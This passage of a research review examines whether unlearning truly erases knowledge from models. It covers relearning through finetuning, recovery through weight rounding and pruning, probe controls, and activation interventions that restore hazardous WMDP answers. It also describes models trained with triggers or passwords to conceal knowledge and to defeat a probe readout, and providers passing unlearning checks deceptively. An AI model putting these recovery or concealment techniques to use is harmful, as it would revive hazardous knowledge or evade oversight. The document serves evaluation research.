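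An evaluator who finetuned on B and tested on A might conclude that A was gone. But models recovered more when Qian and colleagues finetuned them on ordinary text instead of multiple-choice questions. In that test, the earlier groups gained an average of 10% when the finetuning used later ones. Some of what the first test had missed was therefore still there. Deeb and Roger had warned that their test might fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model. Evaluators can make this failure less likely by randomly choosing the split themselves after the developer has finished. The finetuning set would then probably include facts from every group and could weaken every block. If each fact had its own block, as with Cleo's extension in model B, even a random split might not help.

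Sondej and Yang try to explain why finetuning a model on other facts can restore one it had unlearned. They computed the changes needed to make a model unlearn that Paris is the capital of France, and found that the same changes affected "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly. Most of the activity inside the model was common to both sentences, so the unlearning mainly damaged shared mechanisms. Ordinary finetuning can repair those mechanisms, which also restores the supposedly forgotten fact.

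CIR finds patterns of activity common to many texts and removes them from the calculation before changing any weights. It was used to unlearn WMDP facts from Llama-3.1-8B, which was then finetuned on 80% of the facts and tested on the rest. CIR reduced accuracy after finetuning by 80 times as much as the best competing method on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity, while increasing the model's error on ordinary text by only 0.1%. The ratios are large partly because the competing methods barely lowered accuracy. A model unlearned with a version of CIR that used no retain set still scored 51% on biology after the finetuning, but without a comparison model that never learned the facts, it is unclear how much of that score came from knowledge rather than good guessing.

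### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) classify forgetting by whether finetuning reverses it and whether it also ruins the model's other abilities. Ideally, forgetting is irreversible and leaves other abilities intact. They found this extremely hard to achieve, and describe their one example as only "seemingly" irreversible. Most of the single unlearning requests they tested on Yi-6B, an open model, had reversible effects. For two of the methods, finetuning restored accuracy on the forget set to about 77%, compared with 78.9% before unlearning.

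In those tests, however, Xu and colleagues finetuned on the entire forget set, which can teach the material as well as uncover it. A model that had never seen those scientific abstracts and code samples might also have predicted them fairly well after one pass of finetuning. They infer that the information was only suppressed, but the results don't establish that without testing such a model. Recovery after finetuning on other data would be better evidence, and they report that this also happens, though more slowly. Their term "irreversible" has a limited meaning, since they restricted the finetuning data to the size of the forget set.

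A model badly damaged by unlearning may be unable to relearn anything, even if its weights still hold the knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), relearning tests on 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after a variant of it. Some other versions recovered little, but they had also lost their general abilities.

The evaluator can check whether a model resists relearning simply because it fails to learn by teaching it something harmless at the same time. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes finetuning unlearned models on news articles and measuring both their progress on this new task and the return of the forgotten material. The model unlearned with the paper's own method scored 85.2 on the new task, while its score on the forgotten material rose by 0.9. The model unlearned with a standard method scored 82.0, with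 a rise of 2.9. The first model's resistance was therefore not simply a failure to learn. However, finetuning on news is a weak attack on unrelated knowledge, so this check would be more informative alongside a stronger attack.

### Recovering knowledge by rounding

Some changes to the weights bring knowledge back without using any data. Developers often quantise a model, which means storing each weight less precisely to save memory. With four bits, each weight can take only 16 values, so the software rounds it to the nearest one. Suppose the values are 0.1 apart, and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.33. Both numbers round to 0.3, so the change disappears. If this happens to nearly all the weights, the quantised unlearned model is almost the same as the quantised original, and it may answer like the original.

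*QUAIL* (2026) gives this explanation and says that rounding cancels unlearning if most weights have moved by less than half the distance between adjacent rounded values. That condition is too loose. If the values are 0.1 apart, a weight that moves from 0.34 to 0.38 meets it but now rounds to 0.4 instead of 0.3. If the original weights are spread evenly, a shift of 40% of the distance changes the rounded value of 40% of them. A shift of 1% changes only about one weight in 100, so mostly the very small changes vanish.

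The rounding rule contains no facts about biology or phone numbers, so rounding cannot add them to a model. If a rounded model produces a long, specific answer that it could not have guessed, the information was already in the weights. Rounding therefore avoids the main difficulty of relearning tests, although a small rise in a multiple-choice score could still come from a change in how the model guesses.

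Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, can work similarly if it removes the changes that unlearning made. Łucki and colleagues searched for weights that mattered for the hazardous questions but not for general knowledge. Removing these, about 0.9% of the RMU model's weights, raised its biology score from 29.9% to 54.0%. They used hazardous material to choose the weights, so this test brings in more outside information than rounding does. But deleting so few weights is much more likely to have removed an obstacle than to have created the knowledge.

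Rounding doesn't always recover the knowledge. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that rounding alone recovered only a limited amount of private information, but recovered more when combined with other methods. *KUDA* (2026) introduces an unlearning method whose effects largely survived both 8-bit and 4-bit rounding. Larger changes to the weights can make unlearning survive rounding without removing the knowledge. Xu and colleagues also found that finetuning could restore knowledge in some badly damaged models where rounding and special prompts failed.

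### When nothing comes back

A relearning test can fail because the evaluator chose unsuitable training settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compares finetuning with five optimisers, the rules that decide how each training step changes the weights. Three of them were useless as tests. SGD, a common optimiser, recovered nothing from any model, so an evaluator who had used it alone would have passed every unlearning method. Another ruined all the models. Very small training steps also recovered nothing, and very large ones destroyed the model.

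As expected, the unlearned models all eventually regained the knowledge when trained long enough on a mixture that included the forget set, so the test is whether they regain it faster than a model that never learned it would acquire it. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) makes this kind of comparison by finetuning each model on a random tenth of the forget set and measuring how much of a forgotten answer the model must be given before it can complete the rest. The model trained without the forget set stayed poor at this. Most of the unlearned models improved to some extent, but a modified version of NPO stayed close to the never-learned model.

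A successful recovery sets an upper limit on the data and computing needed to get the knowledge back. A failed attempt sets only a lower limit, and only for the methods the evaluator tried. Suppose an evaluator uses several optimisers and question formats, with up to 1,000 examples each, and the unlearned model never does better than the never-learned one. Recovering the knowledge by those methods then takes more than 1,000 examples. Someone else might still recover it with a format the evaluator left out, or by rounding the weights, which takes no examples.

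## What does reading a model's activations reveal?

A model's activations may contain an answer that the model doesn't output. An evaluator with white-box access can look for this hidden knowledge without changing the model, usually by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the activations at one layer.

To train a probe, the evaluator runs the model on many labelled inputs, such as statements marked true or false, and records the activations. A linear probe, the most common kind, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and predicts "true" if the total exceeds a threshold. Training adjusts the probe's weights to fit its predictions to the labels, while leaving the model's own weights unchanged. The evaluator then tests the probe on new inputs, usually at every layer, because information that is easy to read in the middle of a network may be unreadable near the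 end.

A probe can learn the answer from its own training labels. If an evaluator trains it on several wordings of "What is Cleo's extension?", each labelled 7351, it will soon predict 7351 for any model whose activations show that the question is about Cleo, including a model that never had the number. A probe can also miss information stored in a form it can't read. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of activations, so it misses information that depends on how two of them interact. In a study of very small networks, *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) found that training on other outputs weakened the trace of a suppressed feature, but stronger probes could still read some of it. Both errors are hard to measure on an unlearned model, although Srivastava's theorem on probes assumes the error rates are known.

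### Controls for a probe

The best protection against the first error is to test a probe on facts left out of its training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) does this with models trained on sequences that follow formal rules, some of which finetuning later "deletes". The probe trains only on sequences that use the kept rules and is then tested on sequences in which a deleted rule replaces a kept one. A high score therefore means that the model still represents deleted rules in the same way as kept ones. A low score is harder to interpret, because the model might still represent the deleted rules in some other way.

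A second control is to shuffle the training labels and retrain the probe. The labels then have no real relationship to the activations, so the probe's scores show how well it can do by chance.

Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, used both controls to study whether models still encode passages they have memorised, such as the opening of a common software licence. They trained probes to tell memorised passages from unmemorised paraphrases, then tested them on a passage left out of training. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50%, as expected. But probes trained to tell one set of unmemorised paraphrases from another reached roughly 70% on GPT-2 Medium and 80% on Mistral-7B at some layers. These paraphrases differed only in wording, so anyone who omitted this control would have mistaken differences in wording for memory.

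After subtracting the paraphrase scores, Rupa and Andy found an average gap of 19 to 35 points in three models. Memory doesn't account for all of that gap, since in a further test an untrained copy of the small model Pythia-70M, with random weights, showed a gap of 19 points, compared with 32 for the trained model. But the trained model's gap was largest in the middle layers, while the random model's was largest in the first layer and disappeared by the last.

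Rupa and Andy then applied four unlearning methods to Pythia-70M, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. The probe's score at the last layer was 93% before unlearning and between 86% and 93% afterwards, and they conclude that the methods did not reach the encoding. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because 93% and 86% are the scores that 13 and 12 right answers out of 14 would give. The best of five layers also still reached 93% about one time in 20 when they shuffled the labels.

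Better evidence comes from a small model that had memorised nine secrets, because it could be compared with a model that had never memorised them. The first model was trained to imitate the second until it no longer produced the secrets. A probe still scored 92% on the first model, compared with 66% on the second.

That comparison is the third control, and it matters most when the probe has trained on the forgotten material. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made image classifiers unlearn one of ten categories, then trained a linear probe on all ten. Guessing would give 10%. On a model retrained from scratch without the forgotten category, aeroplanes, the probe scored 45.1%, because features learned from other pictures also help to recognise aeroplanes. It scored 98.2% on the original model and between 46.0% and 83.4% on the unlearned ones. An unlearned model that scored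 about 45% on this probe would therefore show no sign of surviving knowledge.

A model can match a retrained model on one probe and still differ from it internally. A method called SCRUB scored 46.0% on the probe, less than a percentage point above retraining. But on a measure of how similarly two models represent the same pictures, where 1 is a perfect match, SCRUB's similarity to the retrained models was 0.52, while separately retrained models averaged 0.80 with one another.

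### A theory of hidden information

In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically that suppressing an output and losing the information within the network depend on different parts of that network. The layers before the last turn the text so far, C, into a list of activations, R. The last layer turns R into a score for every word in the vocabulary, and the software uses these scores to draw the next word, Z. The sensitive content, such as the right answer to a question, is S.

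The argument concerns one direction, v, in the space of possible activations. R's position along v is an average value, μ_S, which depends on the sensitive content, plus random noise with variance τ². The final layer's sensitivity to v is ε, meaning that moving R one unit along v changes each word's score by at most ε, apart from any shift common to all the words, which leaves their probabilities unchanged.

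The first bound concerns what the activations contain:

I(S; R) ≥ ½ log(1 + N(μ_S)/τ²).

Here I is mutual information, the measure that Deeb and Roger used, and N(μ_S) measures how widely the averages for different contents are spread. If the averages follow a bell curve, N(μ_S) equals their variance. The minimum amount of information that the activations must carry about the content grows as the signal along v gets stronger relative to the noise.

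The second bound concerns what the output reveals:

I(S; Z | C) ≤ ε² · Var(μ_S).

The next word gives someone who already has the text so far at most as much information as the variance of the averages times the square of the final layer's sensitivity.

Suppose the averages follow a bell curve with a variance of 3 and the noise has a variance of 1. The activations then carry at least one bit about the content. If ε is 0.01, the next word reveals at most 0.0004 bits. Lowering ε to zero would reduce the next word's upper bound to zero without changing the activations' lower bound, which doesn't depend on ε.

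The proof assumes that the noise is independent of both the text and the content. But an ordinary language model computes R from the text with no randomness, so the text and the content together determine the "noise", and it can't vary independently of them. Strictly speaking, the theorem covers only networks with noise added to their activations.

A more serious problem is that neither quantity measures what the model knows. If every question has one right answer, the output reveals nothing new to anyone who has the question and an answer sheet. The second quantity is then zero even for the original model, which answers every question correctly. The first quantity counts activations that only show which question someone asked, because anyone with an answer sheet can use them to find the answer. For example, if the activations show that the question is about when the World Health Organization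 was founded, the answer must be 1948. A model that never learned the date would therefore also pass a test based on the first quantity. Deeb and Roger's definition avoids both problems because it is based on what would differ if the organisation had been founded in another year.

The conclusion is still right, for a simpler reason. If one part of the last hidden layer contains 7351 and the final layer gives that part zero weight, the output can't reveal the number. Yong and colleagues prove that a classifier can similarly match a retrained model's outputs exactly while its activations differ. Hidden information is therefore possible, but only experiments can show whether unlearning leaves any.

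Reisizadeh and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no probe with one that generates whole answers. At each layer, they trained a copy of the model's final layer on 80% of the forget set and tested it on the other 20%. On three benchmarks, these probes recovered substantial material from unlearned models whose own outputs revealed little. On open questions about hazardous biology, models unlearned with RMU leaked more than those unlearned with NPO, although Li and colleagues' linear probes had found little after RMU. Those probes may have missed information because they only chose among four options.

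However, Reisizadeh and colleagues compare the unlearned models only with the original, not with one that never learned the material. In one example, they asked what year the entertainer Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. After NPO the model answered 2004, but a probe at a late layer gave the right year, 2005. The couple's civil partnership in December 2005 was widely reported, so a model that had never seen the news article in the forget set might also have learned the year elsewhere or guessed it. The researchers also trained the probes on four fifths of the forget set, so some of the held-out answers may have been easier to infer unless the split kept related questions together.

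### Reading which answer a model recognises

Police examiners sometimes show a suspect the true detail of a crime among plausible false ones and look for a stronger reaction to the true one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* adapts this idea to multiple-choice questions. The evaluator starts with questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each question, the evaluator records the activations at the end of every option, then subtracts the average for the wrong options from the activations for the right option. Averaging these differences over all the questions gives a "recognition direction". On a new question, the evaluator picks the option whose activations lie furthest along that direction.

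Ten known questions were enough to find a useful direction in one model. The test questions are always different from those used to find the direction, so the readout can't have learned their answers from its labels. In eight models told to contradict what they knew, the readout found the right answer 70% to 87% of the time. On questions the models really could not answer, it was right 28% to 40% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

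The readout also worked on models trained to conceal knowledge, but mostly failed after unlearning:

| Model | Right answer found | Right answer found on unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to answer wrongly without a trigger | 85% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, locked with a password | 93% | about 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after RMU | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after RMU | 36% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after NPO | 38% | 35% |

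Before unlearning, the readout scored 85% on both the Gemma and the Qwen model. Its score on Zephyr-7B fell less, from 91% to 46% after RMU and to 51% after NPO, which the paper calls a partial drop. Unlearning only cybersecurity also lowered the score on biology from 91% to 68% and on chemistry from 76% to 51%, so some of the effect is damage to knowledge that the unlearning wasn't meant to remove.

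The paper treats a fall to the baseline as evidence that the knowledge is gone. But it counts knowledge as erased when prompts can't recover it, even if light finetuning can. The readout therefore supports a claim about what the model can use in its current state, not about what its weights hold. Because RMU pushes activations away from their usual positions, a readout fitted to ordinary activations would probably fail even if the facts survived elsewhere in the weights. A positive control scored 75%, which shows that the method worked where activations were intact, but not that it could read disrupted ones. Łucki and colleagues had restored most of an RMU model's score with ten examples, and *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* reports that changing only the activations closed 64% of the gap for NPO.

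### Why other readouts give different results

Other researchers have found that much more knowledge remains after unlearning. *Suppression is not Deletion* tested four methods for making code-writing models with about 7 billion parameters forget outdated ways of calling software libraries. At every stage of unlearning, linear probes distinguished outdated calls from current ones as well as in the original model, and a little finetuning made the model write the outdated calls again.

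This doesn't directly contradict the lie detector result. The code study used different unlearning methods, including gradient ascent but not RMU or NPO, and its probe had an easier task. Outdated and current calls are worded differently, so a probe might tell them apart by their wording, as Rupa and Andy's did with paraphrases. Probing a model that had never seen the outdated calls would show how much of the score comes from wording. That the behaviour returned after finetuning is stronger evidence of suppression, provided the finetuning didn't reteach the calls.

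In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) test whether a model knows a subject, such as Harry Potter, without looking for particular answers. They record the model's activations on a question about the subject and on a copy of the question with the identifying names replaced, then subtract one set from the other. They expect the differences for many questions to point in similar directions if the model knows the subject, and to scatter if it doesn't.

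In all ten models that Peleg and colleagues tested, differences for Harry Potter questions were much more closely aligned than differences for questions about TOFU's invented authors. Knowledge may not explain all of this, because the 100 TOFU questions cover at least five unrelated people, while the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained without the subject would be the ideal comparison, but they consider it too expensive and use the invented authors instead.

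Unlearning by gradient ascent reduced one Llama model's score on the forget set to zero but left the alignment almost unchanged. RMU disturbed the alignment more but did not eliminate it, while the lie detector's readout fell almost to the baseline after RMU. The alignment and the lie detector's readout measure different things, since a model could treat Harry Potter as a familiar subject without retaining the answers to particular questions.

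Scatter also doesn't reliably indicate that knowledge is hard to recover. When Peleg and colleagues put examples in the prompt, they recovered less from models with more scattered differences (a correlation of −0.51). But on related measures, optimised prompts and changes to the activations were more successful when there was more scatter (0.45 and 0.48). They suggest that scattered activations offer those attacks more directions to exploit, but they haven't tested this explanation. An evaluator who used scatter to choose the safer of two models could choose differently depending on the attack.

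### Models trained against the probe

Developers can also use a probe during unlearning, by training the model until the probe fails, but the same probe is then a poor test of the result. Rupa and Andy trained Pythia-70M so that a linear probe could no longer separate memorised passages from paraphrases. A new probe at the last layer then misclassified every held-out passage. Reversing its predictions would give 100% accuracy, so its score of 0% does not prove erasure. Rupa and Andy recommend reporting whichever is higher, the accuracy or 100% minus the accuracy. The shuffled-label baseline needs the same correction, because the correction also raises the scores of useless probes.

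Reisizadeh and colleagues trained against several of their answer-writing probes at once, making the information harder for probes to read. This helped against relearning on news articles but gave no advantage over NPO on TOFU. When they later finetuned the models on part of the forget set, their model's score for reproducing the news text rose to 26.8, compared with 41.5 for a model unlearned with NPO. On TOFU, both models reached 20.4.

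*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* itself gives the clearest evidence that the readout can miss knowledge a model has. It describes a model trained to answer correctly when a trigger is present, to answer wrongly otherwise, and to defeat the readout. With the trigger, the model got 71% of the questions right, so it plainly had the knowledge. Without the trigger, the readout found the right answer 34% of the time, against 31% for questions whose answers the model didn't know, and more powerful probes did no better.

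### Checking a provider's claim

*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhu and Liu, 2026) shows that checks on a model's outputs can't establish whether a company asked to remove data has done anything at all. A company whose model was unchanged inside could pass three such checks 97.0% of the time on average when the request was to forget a whole category, and 97.7% when it was to forget individual examples.

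Their alternative compares the activations of the original and the submitted model on the forget set. It measures whether different parts of the network become active, how far the activations move, whether each example keeps the same nearest neighbours, and how close it stays to similar examples. The same measurements on matched examples from the retain set show how much the whole model has drifted. The check accepts the claim of unlearning only if at least two of the four measures change more on the forget set than random regrouping of the examples would explain. It correctly identified genuine unlearning 98.9% of the time for categories and 94.9% for individual examples, and rejected more than 99% of the deceptive submissions.

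The verifier needs both models, the forget set, matched retained examples and a further reference set. The models must run in software that reports their activations accurately. The verifier doesn't need the weights or the training records. However, an outsider who receives only the finished model can't use the method, because they don't have the original to compare it with. Zhou and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers, not language models.

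A verdict counted as correct if it matched whether the provider had run an unlearning method, even if the knowledge remained. On one set of pictures, the check accepted two methods, Amnesiac and SSD, more than 98% of the time. With the same pictures and type of network, Yong and colleagues could still read the forgotten category from 74.7% of its pictures after Amnesiac and 70.2% after SSD, compared with 45.1% after retraining. Zhou and colleagues found that a provider who left out only three quarters of a category when retraining passed 84% of the time. The deceptive models were built to fool output checks, not to imitate the internal changes that unlearning causes. Zhou and colleagues argue that imitating those changes would be costly, but the rejection rate doesn't measure how well the check would catch a provider who tried.

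## What does changing parts of a model reveal?

An evaluator who has the weights can also run an intervention, which means changing part of the model and seeing whether its answers change. An intervention can show more than a probe because the answers come from the model itself, while a probe's classifier may have learned them from its labels. If an evaluator disables model B's gate and B then prints 7351, the digits must have come from B's table, since disabling the gate doesn't add digits to the model.

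In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a two-choice test of 129 questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They then turned down one internal feature linked to refusal, and accuracy rose to 93%, or about 58 more right answers. Turning down one feature can't supply the right choice for each question, so the answers must have come from the rest of the network.

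### How much could the change itself contain?

This reasoning assumes that the change contains too little information to be the source of the answers. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, so a change that carries b bits can encode at most b/2 answers. Disabling a gate carries about one bit, but other changes can carry far more. For example, a direction in the activations of a mid-sized language model is a list of about 4,000 numbers. At 16 bits each, they could in principle encode the answers to all 1,987 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions many times over.

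As with the optimised prompt that Feng and colleagues criticised, capacity alone therefore doesn't show whether a change to the model supplied the answers. It also matters how the evaluator chose the numbers, because a direction computed from one set of questions can't contain the answers to unrelated questions.

Activations copied from the original model may already contain the answer, and this risk is greatest when the evaluator copies them separately for each question. *TULIP* (2026), which introduces an unlearning method, discusses this problem in activation patching, where researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. Typically, they disrupt a model's processing of "The Space Needle is located in", restore the normal activations at one layer, and check whether "Seattle" returns. If it does, the restored activations may have contained the answer, or the later layers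 may have supplied it. To find out which, *TULIP* describes copying activations into a model that never learned the fact. Beyond a certain layer, which varied widely between inputs, that model could turn them into the right answer as well as a model that had learned it.

Activations copied from those later layers already contain the answer, so if an unlearned model answers correctly after receiving them, that isn't evidence of what its own weights hold.

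An evaluator can test for this by making the same change to a reference model that never learned the knowledge and subtracting its score, as in a relearning test. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) uses a model trained only on the retain set as the reference. The paper scores only names and other specific terms, because a model can predict the stock phrases around them without knowing the fact.

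A second control is to make a random change of the same size, such as restoring randomly chosen neurons, to see whether any disturbance would have the same effect. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off hidden behaviours in 16 models by pushing activations along a direction taken from a probe, but this worked no better than pushing them along random directions.

### Restoring features in image classifiers

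Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested 12 unlearning methods by restoring features inside image classifiers. They found the features with a sparse autoencoder. This small network converts a list of activations into a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Only a few features are active at once (16 or 32 in this study), so each may correspond to something a person can recognise.

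Researchers made one classifier forget birds and another petrol pumps. For each category, they chose the features that best predicted it, 20 for birds and 40 for petrol pumps. Setting these features to zero in the original model lowered accuracy on the category by 83 to 99 percentage points, while accuracy on the other categories changed by less than one point.

They then showed each picture to both the original model and the unlearned one, and changed the chosen features in the unlearned model to

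unlearned value + α · (original value − unlearned value).

Setting α to 1 would restore the original value. Jang and colleagues set it to 10, so a feature with a value of 3 in the original model and 1 after unlearning would become 21 instead of returning to 3.

They made this change at each of three layers in turn. The table gives the best result for six of the methods:

| Method | Birds recognised after unlearning | Birds after restoration | Petrol pumps recognised after unlearning | Petrol pumps after restoration |
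|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the category | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Training on random labels | 0% | 100% | 0% | 99.8% |
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100% | 0% | 95.9% |
| SSD | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0% | 38.6% |
| Bad-T | 9.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 7.4% |
| EU-K | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Eight of the 12 methods exceeded 80% on both categories, and Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress the category. But one of those eight is retraining, which serves as a control. Here, retraining meant finetuning a model without the forgotten category after it had already trained on a large general collection of pictures. Its result was almost as high as the best of the others. At the earliest of the three layers, the retrained model recovered 43% of the petrol pumps, more than most of the unlearned models did.

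Jang and colleagues attribute this to features of birds and petrol pumps that the model learned from the general collection. That is plausible, and would mean retraining didn't erase those features. But it doesn't explain how the retrained model linked them to its "bird" output, since its finetuning included no pictures with that label. Jang and colleagues took the restored features from the original model, which had already recognised the bird in each picture, and amplified them. The amplified features may have supplied the answer, or pushed the activations so far from normal that the model ruled out the other nine categories.

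The zeros for EU-K are also ambiguous, because it resets some layers and retrains them. If the retrained layers come after the one where the features were restored, they may be unable to use the original model's features, even if earlier layers still represent birds well.

### Networks small enough to read

In very small networks, researchers can check directly whether the weights still hold a piece of knowledge. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, used two-layer networks whose inputs are on/off switches. A network typically has 16 switches in four groups of four, and it has to report whether all the switches in at least one group are on. Each group stands for a piece of knowledge. The first layer's weights show which groups the network has learned, because the neurons that detect a group have clearly positive weights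 on its switches.

Researchers used three methods to make networks forget one group. The first was gradient ascent. The second, called a task vector, finetunes a copy of the network to recognise the group better, then subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. The third, distillation, trains a student network to imitate the original using only data about the other groups. The researchers adjusted each method until a test network never recognised the forgotten group but still recognised the others as well as possible.

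They then measured how far the weights that encoded the group had changed in pattern, where 0 means no change and 1 means no resemblance to the original. They also finetuned the networks for up to 60 passes through the data and counted how many it took to recognise the group 80% of the time:

| Method | Change in the group's encoding | Finetuning on the forgotten group | Finetuning on all groups | Finetuning on the other groups only |
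|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 passes | 9 passes | 37 passes; 54% of runs failed |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 passes | 10 passes | 14 passes; 17% of runs failed |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 passes | all runs failed | all runs failed |

After gradient ascent, the network no longer recognised the group, but the pattern of weights that encoded it was almost unchanged. The weights showed, without a probe, that the knowledge was only suppressed. In 46% of runs, the network recognised the group again after finetuning on only the other groups.

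For distillation, the change of about 1 is weaker evidence of removal. Student networks usually start from new random weights, so even one that had learned the forgotten group would probably encode it in different neurons and look unrelated to the original. The failed recoveries are better evidence, but the network failed to learn the forgotten group even when finetuned on all groups. Kodama and colleagues suggest that the new encoding has little room for another group. If so, the failures partly reflect difficulty in learning rather than the absence of the old knowledge.

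They also examined how finetuning restores a group. After unlearning with a task vector, 91% to 100% of the size of the weight changes made by finetuning lay along the line between the unlearned and original weights. For a random change to four weights, the average would be about 42%. They conclude that finetuning reverses the unlearning instead of disturbing it at random. However, the measure doesn't distinguish movement towards the original weights from movement away from them. The four switches in a group also play the same role, so training may tend to raise or lower their weights together, which would produce high percentages in either direction. The best sign that the weights moved back is that the group returned.

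### Neurons in unlearned language models

Researchers can't read a large language model's weights in this way, but they may be able to interpret some of its parts. Jasmine Shone, who worked in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic make the case for neurons. In each layer of a language model, thousands of neurons add to the activations h that pass through the network:

h → h + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

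Here aᵢ is neuron i's activation, which depends on the text, and wᵢ is the neuron's output vector, a fixed list of numbers. The text therefore changes only how much of this vector the neuron adds.

Many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons because a single neuron often becomes active on several unrelated kinds of text. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what each neuron adds to the output. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active on a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the sampled cases, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

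*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* applied this approach to publicly available models that had unlearned WMDP's cybersecurity material and found that most of the unlearning methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it". A Chinese press account, 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), gives detailed figures.

On the usual test, which compares answer letters, some of the unlearned models scored close to 25%. Shone and Dunlap removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the full answers. Of the 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning.

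This is good evidence that knowledge remained, but it would be stronger if someone also tested a model that never learned the subject, to see how well it scores. That model would probably score above 25%, because some right answers are longer or sound more natural than the wrong ones. Questions with such answers are also likely to be over-represented among those the original model got right.

According to 新智元, unlearning hides the models' answers in two main ways. With the methods that looked most successful on the usual test, cybersecurity text acts as a trigger that disrupts the model's internal calculations. Shone and Dunlap compare this to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only certain inputs set off. The other methods, which include gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, block the answer near the output. The answer seems to form partway through the layers before the last ones suppress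 it. In these models, unlearning had multiplied the activations of some neurons that fire on all text by a factor of 3 to 50, or several hundred with TAR.

Two interventions support the claim that the answers were hidden. In models unlearned with K-FADE and CUT, cybersecurity questions shifted the activations in a common direction. Before that direction was removed, the right answer ranked first on 32% to 47% of questions, and afterward it ranked first on 72% to 84%. If these shares cover the same questions as before, both methods were among the nine that had seemed to remove most of the answers, so some of those nine also only suppressed knowledge.

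In several other models, restoring a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning made some of the right answers the top choice again. Even so few neurons could contain a substantial part of a fact. In the first study, removing a fact took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. Restoring the "John" neuron could also contribute much of what makes a model answer "John". The evidence that the knowledge was only suppressed is therefore strongest if the same few neurons bring back many different answers, or if they are the ones that are active on all text, since turning those down to their normal level would add little information about any particular question.

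Removing a direction is better evidence because it deletes part of the activations without adding anything from the original model. Information could enter only through the choice of direction, and a direction that is an average shift over many questions is poorly suited to storing the answer to each one.

### Which direction to remove

A test that removes a direction can also fail because the evaluator chose the wrong direction. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes experiments on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Unlearning might only have taught these models to refuse questions about hazardous biology. Earlier work had found that refusal depends largely on one direction in the activations, so if the models were only refusing, removing that direction should bring the answers back.

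A clean refusal direction could be found in only one of the six models, which was unlearned with a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU. Removing that direction reduced refusals of harmful requests from 98% to zero but didn't restore the biology answers, and the experiment ruled out a gain of more than 1.4 percentage points. An evaluator who stopped there might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

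The next test used a different direction, the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set prompts. Arditi and Chughtai used this idea in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, where it mostly restored an RMU model's ability to write coherently about hazardous subjects. Removing this direction from the ILU-RMU model raised its biology score from 34.3% to 57.9%, recovering about 61% of its loss from the original model's 73.2%. The RMU model rose from 28.0% to 53.9% and the NPO model from 26.6% to 56.4%. A fourth model recovered 19% of its loss, and the other two showed no confirmed recovery.

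Removing random directions or a similarly constructed control direction had no significant effect. General-knowledge scores stayed flat, so the interventions had not simply repaired the models. The scores are the best of several attempts, up to 16 for some methods, which exaggerates them slightly.

The multiple-choice scores also overstate how well the models could use what they recovered. In a small sample of questions that each model got right only after the intervention, the written reasoning supported the right answer 40% of the time for the RMU model and 47% for the ILU-RMU model. But on questions that the models got right both before and after, the figures were 63% and 60%, so a general weakness in the models caused much of the poor reasoning. The NPO model wrote incoherent text on every subject, even after its score more than doubled.

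Finetuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, gives independent evidence that some of the knowledge was only suppressed. It raised the RMU model's biology score to 69.5% and the NPO model's to 49.3%, while their general-knowledge scores fell slightly. School mathematics is very unlikely to have taught the models about viruses. A third model, GradDiff, gained 28 points on biology but also 30 on general knowledge, so its biology gain may only reflect a broad recovery.

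### Does NPO erase knowledge or hide it?

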